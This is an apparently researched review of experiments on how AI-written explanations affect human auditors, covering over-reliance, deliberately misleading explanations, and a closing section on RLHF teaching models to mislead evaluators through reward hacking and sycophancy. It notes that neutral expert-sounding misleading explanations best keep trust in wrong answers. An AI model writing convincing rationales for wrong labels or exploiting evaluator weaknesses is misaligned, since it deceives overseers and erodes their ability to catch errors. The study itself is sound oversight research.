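If the labeler had written that Answer B leaves the user better off, an auditor could have refuted it in a minute by comparing the interest. In Cox and colleagues' terms, the labeler stated true facts from which the verdict does not follow, rather than inventing a fact. Even whether the verdict follows is debatable, because a preference involves weighing qualities against each other.

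Other rationales give reasons that an auditor can check and that matter to the label. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a request for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, both chose the second response, as the human expert had. The o3-mini rationale cited as strengths that response's emoji, its clearly labeled options and its statement that the advertisements were under 100 characters. The o3 rationale cited two faults in the first response, which broke the limit and never named the product. An auditor can check both faults against the request, and the case for the label would be noticeably weaker if either claim were false, whereas a missing emoji would change very little.

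### Poor reasons for correct labels

The o3-mini label was correct even though its reasons were weak. Correct labels with weak reasons are common enough that an auditor can't treat a poor rationale as a sign of a wrong label. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a judge correctly chose a sympathetic reply to someone whose presentation had gone badly, but gave the reply's bulleted list as the reason.

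Lai and colleagues measured how often a judge's correct label came with a rationale that missed the main reason in a reference explanation. Across many judges and three benchmarks, the share ranged from 1.6 to 62.4 percent. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rates, but it had also written the reference explanations and graded the matches, which probably lowered its rates. Wang and colleagues used reasons from human experts instead and found that even the best models recovered only about 40 percent of them. Both studies measure whether a rationale gives good reasons, which is not quite the same as whether it gives the labeler's real ones. The judge that praised the bulleted list, for example, may have been reporting its real reason.

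Even a direct test of faithfulness would detect wrong labels poorly. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 labels are wrong, and the test flags the rationales of 90 percent of the wrong labels and 30 percent of the right ones. It would flag 4,500 wrong labels and 28,500 right ones, so only about 14 percent of the flagged labels would be wrong. The test could also miss a labeler that faithfully applies a corrupted rubric.

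Such tests can be unreliable because, as Herrewijnen and colleagues note, a model's answer can vary between runs, and removing a comma from the prompt can change it. If a verdict changes when an irrelevant label does, the cause may therefore be general instability. To rule this out, researchers would need to repeat the test and compare the result with the effects of other trivial changes.

Poor rationales may still reveal something about a labeler as a whole. Lai and colleagues used two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, to train copies of the same model. The judges' accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks, but RRM-32B's correct labels came with poor rationales much more often (37 to 62 percent of the time, against 20 to 40 percent). The model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got worse. Because this compares only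 two judges, some other difference between them could explain the result. Still, a team that finds many poor rationales has grounds to examine the labeler more closely, even if it can't tell from the rationales which labels are wrong.

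## What a rationale adds when the AI is wrong

A wrong label can mislead an auditor even without a rationale. In the credit-card case, an auditor who sees only that the labeler preferred Answer B may assume it had a good reason and accept the label without working out the interest. Rationales add to the danger only if auditors accept more wrong labels with a rationale than without one.

### Separating the label from the rationale

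To measure the difference, researchers need three groups of people who judge the same items. One group works without AI help, another sees the AI's answer, and another sees the answer with an explanation. Let a₀, a₁ and a₂ be the accuracy of these groups on the items that the AI got wrong. Then

effect of the label = a₁ − a₀

effect of the rationale = a₂ − a₁

A negative number means people did worse. If only two answers are possible, anyone who gets one of these items wrong has agreed with the AI, so accuracy equals the catch rate. If there are more than two, a person can reject the AI's answer and still be wrong, so accuracy is a poorer measure of whether people followed the AI.

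Some experiments have no group that sees the AI's answer without its rationale. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 crowdworkers each judge the truth of 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Some participants saw only the claim, and others also read an explanation by ChatGPT that included its verdict. When ChatGPT was right, participants who read its explanations were 87 percent accurate, against 61 percent for those without help. When it was wrong, they were 35 percent accurate, against 49 percent without help, so they accepted 65 percent of the wrong verdicts. This 14-point gap combines the effects of the verdict and the reasons, and its size is uncertain because each group had only 16 people.

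### Two experiments with little or no added harm

Megagon Labs presented the experiment closest to a label audit in 2024 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. A language model labeled texts and explained each label, and people then labeled the same texts again. Some worked unaided, some saw the model's label, and some saw both the label and the explanation. One task was to decide how two sentences were logically related, and the other was to identify a text's position on an issue.

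When the model was right, people were more accurate the more help they had. When it was wrong, seeing its label made them less accurate. Adding the explanation didn't change their accuracy further; it neither made the wrong label more convincing nor helped people notice the mistake.

This is the most direct evidence against the idea that rationales add to the harm, but the experiment could have missed an effect of a few points. Megagon Labs' summary gives no effect sizes, and a comparison that uses only the wrong labels has less data. Annotators also didn't have to rely on the model's reasons, because they could read the two short sentences and judge for themselves whether one followed from the other.

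*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) also found no significant effect on accuracy. Its 320 participants read a short table of facts and predicted either whether a person earned more than a certain amount or whether a student passed a course. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right about 70 percent of the time. Three quarters of the participants also read an explanation, which was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive depending on their group. After each of the 20 items, participants learned whether they had been right.

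People followed the AI significantly more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave only a prediction. The increase tapered off for the most persuasive version, perhaps because its exaggerated language put readers off. Accuracy barely changed, even though the AI was usually right and following it more often should have helped. An exploratory analysis suggests this was because reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and in some groups more.

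Overall accuracy can therefore hide a fall in the catch rate. Let p be the share of labels that are right, and suppose that rationales raise acceptance of right labels by g points and acceptance of wrong labels by h points. The auditor's overall accuracy changes by

p × g − (1 − p) × h

If 95 percent of the labels are right, with g at 2 and h at 20, overall accuracy rises by 0.9 points while the catch rate falls by 20 points. A team that judged by overall accuracy would conclude that the rationales helped.

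### Two experiments with added harm

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, did include a group that saw the AI's answer without a further explanation. They asked 623 people without medical training to decide whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma, a skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI was wrong about two of them. All four groups saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, and three also saw a further explanation. The table gives the change in accuracy compared with judging without AI, in percentage points.

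| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Also a heat map of the important areas | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Also similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Also a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

When the AI was wrong, people lost 14.6 points from seeing its answer alone and another 6.5 from seeing its written explanation. In a statistical model that adjusted for differences between participants, the added loss was 4.8 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 9.3). The explanation therefore probably adds harm, but the effect could be very small. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, and Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports the same figures from that version.

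An image classifier made the diagnoses, and GPT-4V wrote explanations to justify whatever the classifier had decided. GPT-4V rarely invented a visual feature. In one case it defended a wrong diagnosis of melanoma by writing that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, but some harmless moles are asymmetrical too, and a lay person would be unlikely to know that.

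*Fool Me Once?* (2024) describes a similar problem among 85 doctors and medical students who read chest X-rays with an AI's help. When the AI was wrong, explanations with correct content misled them into agreeing with it. The credit-card rationale could mislead an auditor in the same way, since every statement in it is true.

In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 257 medical students 15 cases each. For each case, the students divided 100 percentage points among five medications according to how likely each was to be right. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, which was right 73 percent of the time, and divided the points again. Half of the students saw the advice with an explanation. The researchers paid students more for putting more points on the right medication.

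When the AI was right, students put 93.7 percent on the correct medication if they saw the explanation and 87.4 percent if they saw only the advice, a gain of 6.3 points. When the AI was wrong, they put 9.4 percent on the correct medication with the explanation and 14.3 percent without it, a loss of 4.9 points. (A draft's abstract gives a gain of 4.3 and a loss of 4.6, but its results table gives 6.3 and 4.9.) Because the AI was usually right, explanations still raised average accuracy by 3.3 points.

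The loss was much larger among students who had favored the right medication before they saw the advice. That draft, *AI Transparency Paradox*, reports that in cases where the AI was wrong, these students initially put an average of 79.9 percent on the right medication. The average fell to 35.7 percent after they saw the AI's answer alone, and to 21.3 percent after they saw the answer with an explanation. The answer therefore lowered the average by about 44 points, and the explanation lowered it by another 14. In both medical experiments, the explanation accounted for a quarter to a third of the total harm, and the wrong answer itself accounted for the rest.

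Half of the students saw a single recommendation, and the other half saw the AI's top two choices with a probability for each. Explanations of wrong advice lowered students' performance by 6.6 points when the advice came with probabilities and by 3.1 points when it did not. Khanna and colleagues interpret this as evidence that a convincing story turns an uncertain recommendation into a confident one. However, the standard errors are 2.4 and 2.1 points, so the gap could be due to chance, and the result shows only that the probabilities gave students no visible protection.

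Explanations also made students more certain of wrong answers. On a scale from 0.2 (points spread evenly) to 1 (all points on one medication), their average certainty after wrong advice was 0.886 with an explanation and 0.840 without. If auditors respond the same way, they will be less inclined to ask a colleague about the labels that need a second look.

### Judgments without an answer key

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, studied a task that, like many preference comparisons, has no single right answer. MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social benefit, had to choose which of 48 global health proposals to advance. 72 experts and 156 community volunteers screened the proposals using a rubric with objective and subjective criteria. They worked without AI, with a recommendation from GPT-4, or with a recommendation and a written rationale.

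When GPT-4 recommended rejecting a proposal on subjective grounds, evaluators followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale. A rationale made no difference when GPT-4 recommended accepting a proposal or rejecting it on objective grounds.

These figures measure agreement with the AI, which is harmless if the AI is right. A later version of the study compares the evaluators' decisions with those of an independent expert panel. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that recommendations alone improved the decisions, while recommendations with rationales did not, even though evaluators followed them more often. The rationales led evaluators to reject substantially more proposals that the panel would have kept, possibly because a single fault is enough to justify a rejection and the rationales gave them one.

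The panel is an imperfect standard, since an evaluator can disagree with it on a matter of taste without being wrong. Still, if rationales only gave evaluators useful information, evaluators should have agreed more closely with the experts when they saw a rationale than when they saw the recommendation alone. Wright's account suggests that they did not.

### When people know something the AI does not

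An auditor can sometimes see that the labeler has missed something. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) set up this situation in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*. After studying ten past hiring decisions, 752 participants screened job candidates with help from Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the first 20 candidates, the participants and the AI both had ratings of education and experience. For the next 20, the participants also had a rating of personality fit, which counted for more than either of the others, and the researchers told them that the AI did not have it.

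Participants always made their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw a brief version of the AI's reasoning, and a third saw the recommendation with an extensive version. The table shows how often their final decisions agreed with the AI.

| Reasoning shown | First 20 candidates | Next 20, with the extra rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% |
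| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% |

Participants sensibly followed the AI less once they knew more than it did, but their agreement fell less if they saw its reasoning. Seeing the reasoning raised agreement by about four points then, when participants had the best grounds to overrule the AI, compared with one or two points earlier. The length of the reasoning made almost no difference.

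The evidence that this made decisions worse is less clear. The extra rating raised accuracy by 18.2 points with no reasoning shown, 16.2 points with brief reasoning and 15.0 points with extensive reasoning. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning crowded out people's own knowledge. But the reasoning had already made participants slightly more accurate with the first 20 candidates, so they had less room to improve. The main results also do not separate cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong.

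### Explanations for both verdicts

If a one-sided explanation misleads people, adding an explanation for the opposite verdict might correct the error. Si and colleagues tested this with another group of crowdworkers, who saw two paragraphs by ChatGPT side by side, one arguing that a claim was true and the other that it was false.

People who read explanations both for and against a claim made significantly fewer over-reliance errors than people who read a single explanation. In one example, the claim was that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet had more than 13 moons, which was true. To argue that it was false, ChatGPT cited proposals for future missions as proof that other spacecraft had been there, and treated a count of 14 moons as a contradiction of "more than 13". A second explanation could help here because these mistakes are easy to see next to a sound argument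 for the claim.

However, the pair of explanations both added a second argument and left out ChatGPT's verdict, which the single explanation had included. People may have relied less on ChatGPT because they could weigh two arguments, or simply because they were not told its verdict. An audit could not fully reproduce this set-up, because the auditor has to know which label is under review.

The pair of explanations did not make people more accurate overall than reading Wikipedia passages did. People who read the ten most relevant passages, without any explanation, judged 73 percent of all claims correctly, and 54 percent of those on which ChatGPT's single explanation was wrong. They took about two and a half minutes per claim, compared with about one minute for people who read the single explanation. Showing people both the passages and the explanation also reduced over-reliance, but did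 not make them more accurate than the passages alone did.

### Why the results differ

The table shows the effect of adding an explanation to the AI's answer in each experiment. A positive accuracy figure means that people were more accurate with the explanation.

| Experiment | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Megagon Labs, text labels | Higher accuracy | No difference |
| Marusich and colleagues, predictions | More reliance | More reliance, by at least as much |
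| Xu and colleagues, lay people | +4.8 points of accuracy | −6.5 points (−4.8 after adjustment) |
| Khanna and colleagues, medical students | +6.3 points of accuracy | −4.9 points (−14.4 for those who began right) |
| Lane and colleagues, screening proposals | Agreement up 12 points on subjective rejections, right and wrong together | More wrong rejections in the later version |
| Chen and colleagues, hiring | Agreement up 1 to 4 points, right and wrong together | Not separated |
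| Si and colleagues, fact-checking | +26 points for answer and explanation together | −14 points for answer and explanation together |

If rationales add a loss of five to seven points, an auditor who faces 20 wrong labels would accept about one more of them. Nobody wrote the explanations in these experiments to mislead, though, and misleading explanations may have a larger effect. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that misleading explanations lowered medical students' diagnostic accuracy.

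Expertise is one possible reason for the differences. Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming the skin condition in a photograph. Wrong answers from the AI barely changed the physicians' accuracy, with or without an explanation. In an interview with Zewe for *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu suggests that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion.

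This result is weaker than it looks because the physicians' first diagnosis, made without AI, was right only 11.5 percent of the time, so they had little accuracy to lose. A physician who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis would have scored the same. A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task offers some support, because a larger share of students than physicians were right only when the AI was right. But among physicians, that share rose by 19 points when they saw the AI's written explanation before making their own diagnosis.

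Other experiments give less reason to count on expertise. Lane and colleagues found the same effects among experts and volunteers. Michigan Engineering reports that a biased AI model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, and that explanations did not help them recover, even when the explanations visibly highlighted irrelevant parts of the image. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), dermatologists did slightly better with explanations than with the AI's answer alone, but the gain was unrelated to their experience. In Khanna and colleagues' experiment, able but unsure medical students lost 12.4 points when wrong advice came with an explanation, so doubting one's own judgment may matter as much as lacking knowledge.

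Difficulty probably matters too, but not in a simple way. Khanna and colleagues describe the effect of an explanation with a formula that helps here. Let p be the probability that a student gives to the AI's answer before seeing the advice. With five options and an AI that is right 73 percent of the time, the odds that the student gives to that answer afterwards are

p / (1 − p) × 10.8 × w

The factor 10.8 is the weight the answer deserves on its own, which is 0.73 divided by a quarter of 0.27. The factor w is the extra weight the student gives the answer because the explanation is convincing. It equals exp(λq), where q is how good the explanation seems and λ is how easily explanations sway the student. For a student who ignores the explanation, w is 1.

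Suppose the AI's answer is wrong and w is 1.5. A student who first gave the answer a 10 percent chance of being right would go to 55 percent after seeing the bare answer and 64 percent after reading the explanation. A student who started at 60 percent would go to 94 percent and then 96 percent. The explanation is equally persuasive in both cases, but it adds nine or ten points for the first student and only about two for the second, because the bare answer had already convinced the second student.

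Very hard tasks can therefore make explanations look harmless, because people who have no idea of the answer may accept the AI's verdict at once, or may be wrong anyway, as most of the physicians were. Very easy tasks can do the same, because people reject the wrong answer whatever the AI writes. Explanations should have the largest effect on auditors who lean toward the right label but aren't sure. The medical students fit this pattern. Among those who had begun with the right medication, explanations of wrong advice lowered the percentage they put on it by 14.4 points. The drop was only 1.3 points among the others, who already put less than 5 percent on it after seeing the AI's answer alone.

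There is little evidence that feedback teaches people when to distrust explanations. Explanations increased agreement with the AI when Marusich and colleagues told participants after every item whether they had been right, and also when Chen and colleagues deliberately did not. Twenty items may be too few to learn from, especially when the facts in the table only loosely predict a person's income or a student's grade. Auditors usually get no feedback, so experiments without it are closer to their situation.

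The best-fitting explanation is that a rationale's effect depends on whether people can check the answer for themselves. The field experiment comes closest to a direct test, because it used one AI and one pool of evaluators. Rationales made evaluators more likely to agree with the AI's rejections on subjective grounds, but not with its rejections on objective grounds, where evaluators could look up the relevant fact in the proposal. Evaluators who clicked around more before deciding were also more likely to overrule the AI's objective rejections, particularly when it gave a rationale. This does not prove that checking led them to overrule it, since people who already doubted the AI had more reason to look further.

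The other results mostly agree that explanations do more harm when people cannot check the answer themselves. Explanations did no added harm among annotators at Megagon Labs, who could read the two sentences for themselves. They did add harm among lay people, who could see the mole but could not tell whether its uneven shape meant cancer. The main exception is Chen and colleagues' experiment, where participants had the past decisions and the missing rating in front of them, yet seeing the AI's reasoning still made them agree with it more. Being able to check an answer may not help much when checking means weighing several ratings instead of looking up one fact.

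If preference labels resemble the proposals in the field experiment, a rationale is most likely to persuade an auditor on matters of taste, such as how well organized or encouraging Answer B is in the credit-card pair.

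## Experiments with deliberately misleading explanations

The AI systems in those experiments were wrong by accident. Researchers have tested whether deliberately misleading explanations do more harm by picking a wrong answer and having a model argue for it.

### Wrong verdicts on news headlines

In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked 1,192 people to judge 20 statements each, which produced 23,840 ratings. About half judged news headlines and the rest judged trivia. Participants rated each statement from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict on it, and could then change their rating. Some saw only the verdict, and others also saw an explanation. About half of the verdicts were wrong, but the researchers told participants this only at the end.

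The researchers generated the explanations by giving GPT-3, an early language model, a statement followed by "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because" and letting it finish the sentence. An explanation was misleading if it followed the wrong opening. For example, one true headline reported that President Biden was visiting American troops in Poland, and GPT-3 wrote that it was false because he had never visited troops there.

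The table gives the average final ratings, calculated from the paper's regression coefficients.

| Statements | Right verdict | Right verdict, explained | Wrong verdict | Wrong verdict, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines | 1.68 | 1.61 | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True headlines | 3.62 | 3.77 | 2.61 | 2.36 |
| False trivia | 2.29 | 2.27 | 3.48 | 3.47 |
| True trivia | 3.81 | 3.90 | 2.43 | 2.25 |

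On headlines, replacing a right verdict with a wrong one moved the average by 0.71 points for false headlines and 1.01 points for true ones. A misleading explanation moved it another 0.25 points in the wrong direction in both cases. The paper's text gives larger figures, 0.32 and 0.72, but these are statistically significant interaction terms, which compare the effects of explanations across conditions. The paper does not test the 0.25-point shift separately.

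These ratings can be roughly converted into decisions to accept or reject a label. Suppose that individual ratings follow a bell curve around each average, with a standard deviation of 1.13 points (the spread the regression leaves unexplained), and that people accept a wrong verdict when their rating falls on its side of 3. The explanation then raises acceptance of wrong verdicts by about eight percentage points, for both true and false headlines. In the experiments where the AI was wrong by accident, explanations lowered people's accuracy by roughly five to seven percentage points. Deliberately misleading explanations were therefore not clearly more harmful than explanations of accidental errors, at least with a model as weak as GPT-3.

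Explanations added little on trivia. The wrong verdict alone raised the average for false trivia from 2.29 to 3.48, and adding an explanation left it about the same. Participants said they knew less about the false trivia than about the false headlines, so the verdict alone may already have convinced them, as Khanna and colleagues' formula would predict. Danry and colleagues suggest instead that people need less persuading when little is at stake. The version published a year later, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), reports results only for the headlines, which makes the effect look more general than it was in the full experiment.

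### Misleading and honest explanations compared

Both versions of the paper conclude that misleading explanations persuade people more than honest ones. Honest explanations changed ratings of false headlines by 0.39 points on average, and misleading ones by 0.68. For true headlines, the changes were 0.54 and 0.94 points.

The comparison is biased against honest explanations. One of the false headlines announced the hanging of Dick Cheney at Guantánamo Bay. A reader who already rates it 1 cannot lower that rating after an honest explanation, but can raise it by up to four points after a misleading one. Wrong verdicts without explanations would probably also have changed ratings more than right ones, but the papers do not report that comparison. The researchers also did not preregister their comparison of honest and misleading explanations. Their comparison therefore gives no good reason to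 think that a model argues better for wrong answers than for right ones.

### Explanations that do not support the verdict

Danry and colleagues call an explanation logically valid if the verdict must be right whenever the explanation is true. The explanation about Poland is untrue but valid, because the headline would have to be false if Biden had never visited troops there. An invalid explanation would not establish the verdict even if it were true. For example, GPT-3 cited an honor for Anthony Fauci's HIV research to defend a false headline about him winning the Nobel Peace Prize.

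Danry and colleagues found that people believed the wrong verdict on false headlines less when the explanation was invalid (coefficient −0.35 points, p = 0.02). Validity made no significant difference for true headlines. The researchers suggest that training in logic could help people resist misleading explanations.

The evidence for this is thin. The experiment had only 11 false headlines, four with valid misleading explanations and seven with invalid ones. The seven included the Cheney headline and others that many people would have doubted whatever the AI wrote. Danry and colleagues say they limited this analysis to people who saw explanations, but their table lists 11,780 ratings, the total for everyone who judged headlines. If the table is right, part of the difference comes from people who never read the explanations.

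The credit-card rationale is invalid in the same way as the one about Fauci. But good rationales for correct preference labels are rarely valid in this strict sense either, so an auditor can't reject a label just because its rationale is invalid.

### The trust miscalibration gap

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, studied an attacker who controls the explanation but not the answer. They showed 205 participants 40 multiple-choice questions each, on subjects from medicine to law. Every question came with an answer and an explanation by Llama-3.3-70B. For 30 of the 40, the answer was wrong and the explanation argued persuasively for it. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7.

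The paper's main measure is the trust miscalibration gap. For a question q and a style of explanation s, it is

ΔT(q, s) = E[T(q, misleading explanation in style s)] − E[T(q, benign explanation)]

where T is a participant's trust rating and E is the average over participants. The misleading explanation defends a wrong answer and the benign one defends the right answer. A gap of zero means that people trust the wrong answer as much as the right one. A negative gap means that they trust it less, as they should.

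After each rating, participants chose the main reason for it. Their average trust differed by reason:

| Reason for the rating | Right answer | Wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 4.59 | 4.53 | −0.06 |
| Their own knowledge | 5.76 | 4.47 | −1.29 |
| Their trust or distrust of AI | 3.98 | 4.03 | +0.05 |

Participants said they relied on the explanation for about 65 percent of their ratings, and in those cases the gap was not significant. Fan and colleagues conclude that people who rely on a persuasive explanation cannot tell that the answer is wrong.

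That conclusion depends on which ratings the first row includes. A participant who recognized a wrong answer might give it a low rating and credit their own knowledge, which would exclude the rating from that row. Across all ratings, participants trusted wrong answers 0.37 points less than right ones. They were poor at telling the two apart, but better than the first row suggests.

The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of the explanations, because nobody saw a wrong answer without one, and the explanation changed whenever the answer changed from right to wrong. One question asked what keeps food out of the larynx when a person swallows. Without an explanation, participants who had no idea would presumably have trusted a wrong answer as much as a right one, so the gap in trust between right and wrong answers could be near zero even if the explanations had no effect.

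The survey also measured trust rather than acceptance. Participants rated how much they trusted the explanation but never had to accept or reject the answer. An auditor could trust every sentence of the credit-card rationale and still reject the label. An average rating doesn't show how many people would do so. A wrong answer averages 4.5 if half of a group rates it 2 and the other half 7, and also if half rates it 4 and the other half 5. Half of the first group would probably reject the answer, while perhaps nobody in the second would.

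Explanations have still had an effect in studies that recorded people's decisions. Palod and colleagues paid participants for correct judgments and included a group that saw only the answers. They found that one-sided explanations raised acceptance from 57.3 to 66.0 percent, although most of the increase was for right answers.

In *Rethinking Explainable AI* (Masters, Gallagher and colleagues, 2025), 50 people chose a route on a map that showed the travel time for each option. They then saw a recommendation that served someone else, such as a shopkeeper who wanted more passing traffic, and chose again. The recommendation changed their choice 10.7 percent of the time when it came without an explanation, and between 15 and just over 43 percent of the time when it came with a misleading one, depending on the type of explanation.

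Participants could see the travel times, so people do not always use information that would expose a bad recommendation. However, participants lost nothing by choosing a slower route, whereas an auditor is supposed to get the label right. The recommendation without an explanation also came with a ranking of the routes by speed, which probably explains part of the difference.

### Whether knowledge protects people

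Fan and colleagues found that participants who relied on prior knowledge trusted wrong answers about as much as those who relied on the explanation (4.47 and 4.53, not a significant difference), but trusted right answers more. Fan and colleagues present prior knowledge as a protection against misleading explanations because of the resulting wider gap between trust in right and wrong answers. However, an auditor with the same pattern would accept more of the right labels without catching more of the wrong ones.

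The survey's wording may have hidden some of the protection that participants' own knowledge gave them. To credit that knowledge, participants had to select "I am confident in the answer, regardless of the explanation", which suits someone who agrees with the AI better than someone who knows it is wrong. People who spotted an error may instead have selected the option about the explanation, which also covered unconvincing explanations.

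The results for education follow the same pattern. Fan and colleagues report that people with more education resisted misleading explanations better. People with a master's degree rated wrong answers 0.59 points lower than right ones, compared with 0.26 points for people whose education ended with high school. But the two groups rated wrong answers almost the same (4.38 and 4.37). The gaps differed because the master's group rated right answers higher (4.97, compared with 4.63). These figures therefore give no reason to expect that more educated auditors would catch more wrong labels.

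Danry and colleagues did not find a trait that protected people from being misled either. People who did better on a standard test of reflective thinking, three puzzles with intuitive but wrong answers, were not significantly harder to mislead. People who trusted AI more gave more weight to its wrong verdicts, but explanations did not add to this effect. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after a misleading explanation.

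The last result may have cause and effect reversed. Participants rated their knowledge of each topic after they had seen the AI's feedback, so a convincing explanation could have made them feel better informed. They also rated their trust in the AI only at the end, after its feedback had influenced them. Neither measure shows how a person with real expertise would respond.

### Difficulty and tone

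Participants in Fan and colleagues' experiment were much better at spotting wrong answers to easy questions, where their average trust rating was 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones. On hard questions, they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones (4.73 against 4.53). They trusted wrong answers over a point less than right ones in mathematics, law and history, but somewhat more in health and business.

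On hard questions, people trusted wrong answers more than right ones. If they had only been unable to tell the two apart, they should have trusted both equally, so the extra trust suggests that the explanations differed in some other way. The paper describes the benign explanations as having no persuasive framing, but elsewhere it says that both kinds followed the same template. If only the misleading explanations had persuasive framing, that could explain why people trusted them more.

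People kept the most trust in wrong answers when the explanations read like neutral advice from an expert. Open flattery and emotional appeals generally preserved less trust, much as exaggerated language seemed to put readers off in Marusich and colleagues' experiment. An auditor who watches for pushy or manipulative language would therefore miss the most effective misleading explanations.

### From these participants to a trained auditor

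An auditor expects some labels to be wrong, which probably helps. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, people who somewhat distrusted AI at the outset gave wrong answers an average rating of 3.86, compared with 4.80 among people who somewhat trusted it. Unlike education, distrust lowered the ratings of wrong answers, but it also lowered the ratings of right ones, from 5.12 to 4.40. Auditors who expect errors may similarly catch more wrong labels but also reject more right ones.

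Auditors are unlikely to develop this suspicion just by seeing many wrong labels. Three quarters of the answers were wrong, yet average trust fell only from about 4.9 to 4.5 over the session. Trust was around 2 after a participant had distrusted ten answers in a row. Fan and colleagues interpret this as trust wearing away, but naturally skeptical people have more such runs, so the low ratings may come from participants who were skeptical from the start. A team that wants alert auditors probably has to tell them about errors instead of waiting for them to notice.

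Auditors can also look things up. Fan and colleagues' survey displayed a warning whenever participants left the page, and the researchers excluded nine people who left more than five times. This kept participants attentive but discouraged them from checking answers elsewhere. An auditor with a search engine and a calculator should do better on factual questions, though not on matters of taste.

The effect of difficulty probably carries over to professional auditors, because they also face questions they cannot answer. Its size is uncertain, because neither experiment recruited trained professionals or measured what participants knew about a subject before they saw the AI's answer.

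Another reason for caution is that GPT-3 and Llama-3.3-70B are much less capable than the models that now label data, which could probably write more persuasive arguments for a wrong answer. The researchers also did not train either model on which explanations people accept.

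## Whether training on approval teaches models to mislead evaluators

Training might also lead a model to write misleading explanations without being told to. If developers reward a model for answers that people approve of, and people sometimes approve of wrong answers, the model may learn to make its answers convincing rather than correct.

### Correctness, approval and the reward used in training

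Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, explain the danger with three rewards:

- R* is true correctness, as experts without a time limit would judge it.
- R_human is the approval of a person who has limited time.
- R_train is the score used in training, usually from a reward model fitted to human judgments.

R_train reflects people's weaknesses, so if hurried people tend to accept confident arguments, training will produce more confident arguments. R_train and R_human can then both rise while R* stays the same. Raising a score without improving what it is meant to measure is known as reward hacking. It is often easy to spot, as when a model trained on an automatic measure of summary quality writes summaries that people can barely read. Wen and colleagues were concerned with a kind that people do not spot, which they call "U-Sophistry" (unintended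 sophistry). The model becomes better at convincing people that its wrong answers are right, without its developers intending it.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimizing a reward makes a trait more common. Let g be 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it does not, let r be the answer's reward, and let β be the strength of the optimization. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight proportional to e^(βr). The share of answers with the trait then changes by

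Cov(g, e^(βr)) / E[e^(βr)]

where the covariance and the average are taken over the original model's answers. The trait spreads exactly when it tends to occur in answers with high weights, whether or not anyone meant to reward it.

Suppose a model answers questions like the credit-card one correctly half the time, and 20 percent of both its right and its wrong answers are persuasive. People accept 70 percent of the persuasive wrong answers and 40 percent of the plain wrong ones. They accept 80 percent of the persuasive right answers and 60 percent of the plain right ones. If the reward model cannot distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, and its scores give persuasive answers a weight of 4 and plain ones a weight of 1, the covariance is 0.48 and the average weight is 1.6. The share of persuasive answers therefore rises by 0.48 / 1.6, or 30 percentage points. The last column of the table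 shows the result if the reward model can also recognize correct answers and multiplies their weight by 4.

| | Before training | Reward ignores correctness | Reward includes correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Persuasive answers | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Answers people approve | 55% | 62.5% | 67% |
| Wrong answers people accept | 46% | 55% | 55% |
| Answers both wrong and accepted | 23% | 27.5% | 11% |

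The false acceptance rate rises by the same amount in both trained models. When the reward includes correctness, evaluators accept far fewer wrong answers because the model gives fewer of them, but each one is as hard to catch as when the reward ignores correctness. A team that measured only accuracy would see a large improvement and miss that the remaining errors had become harder to catch.

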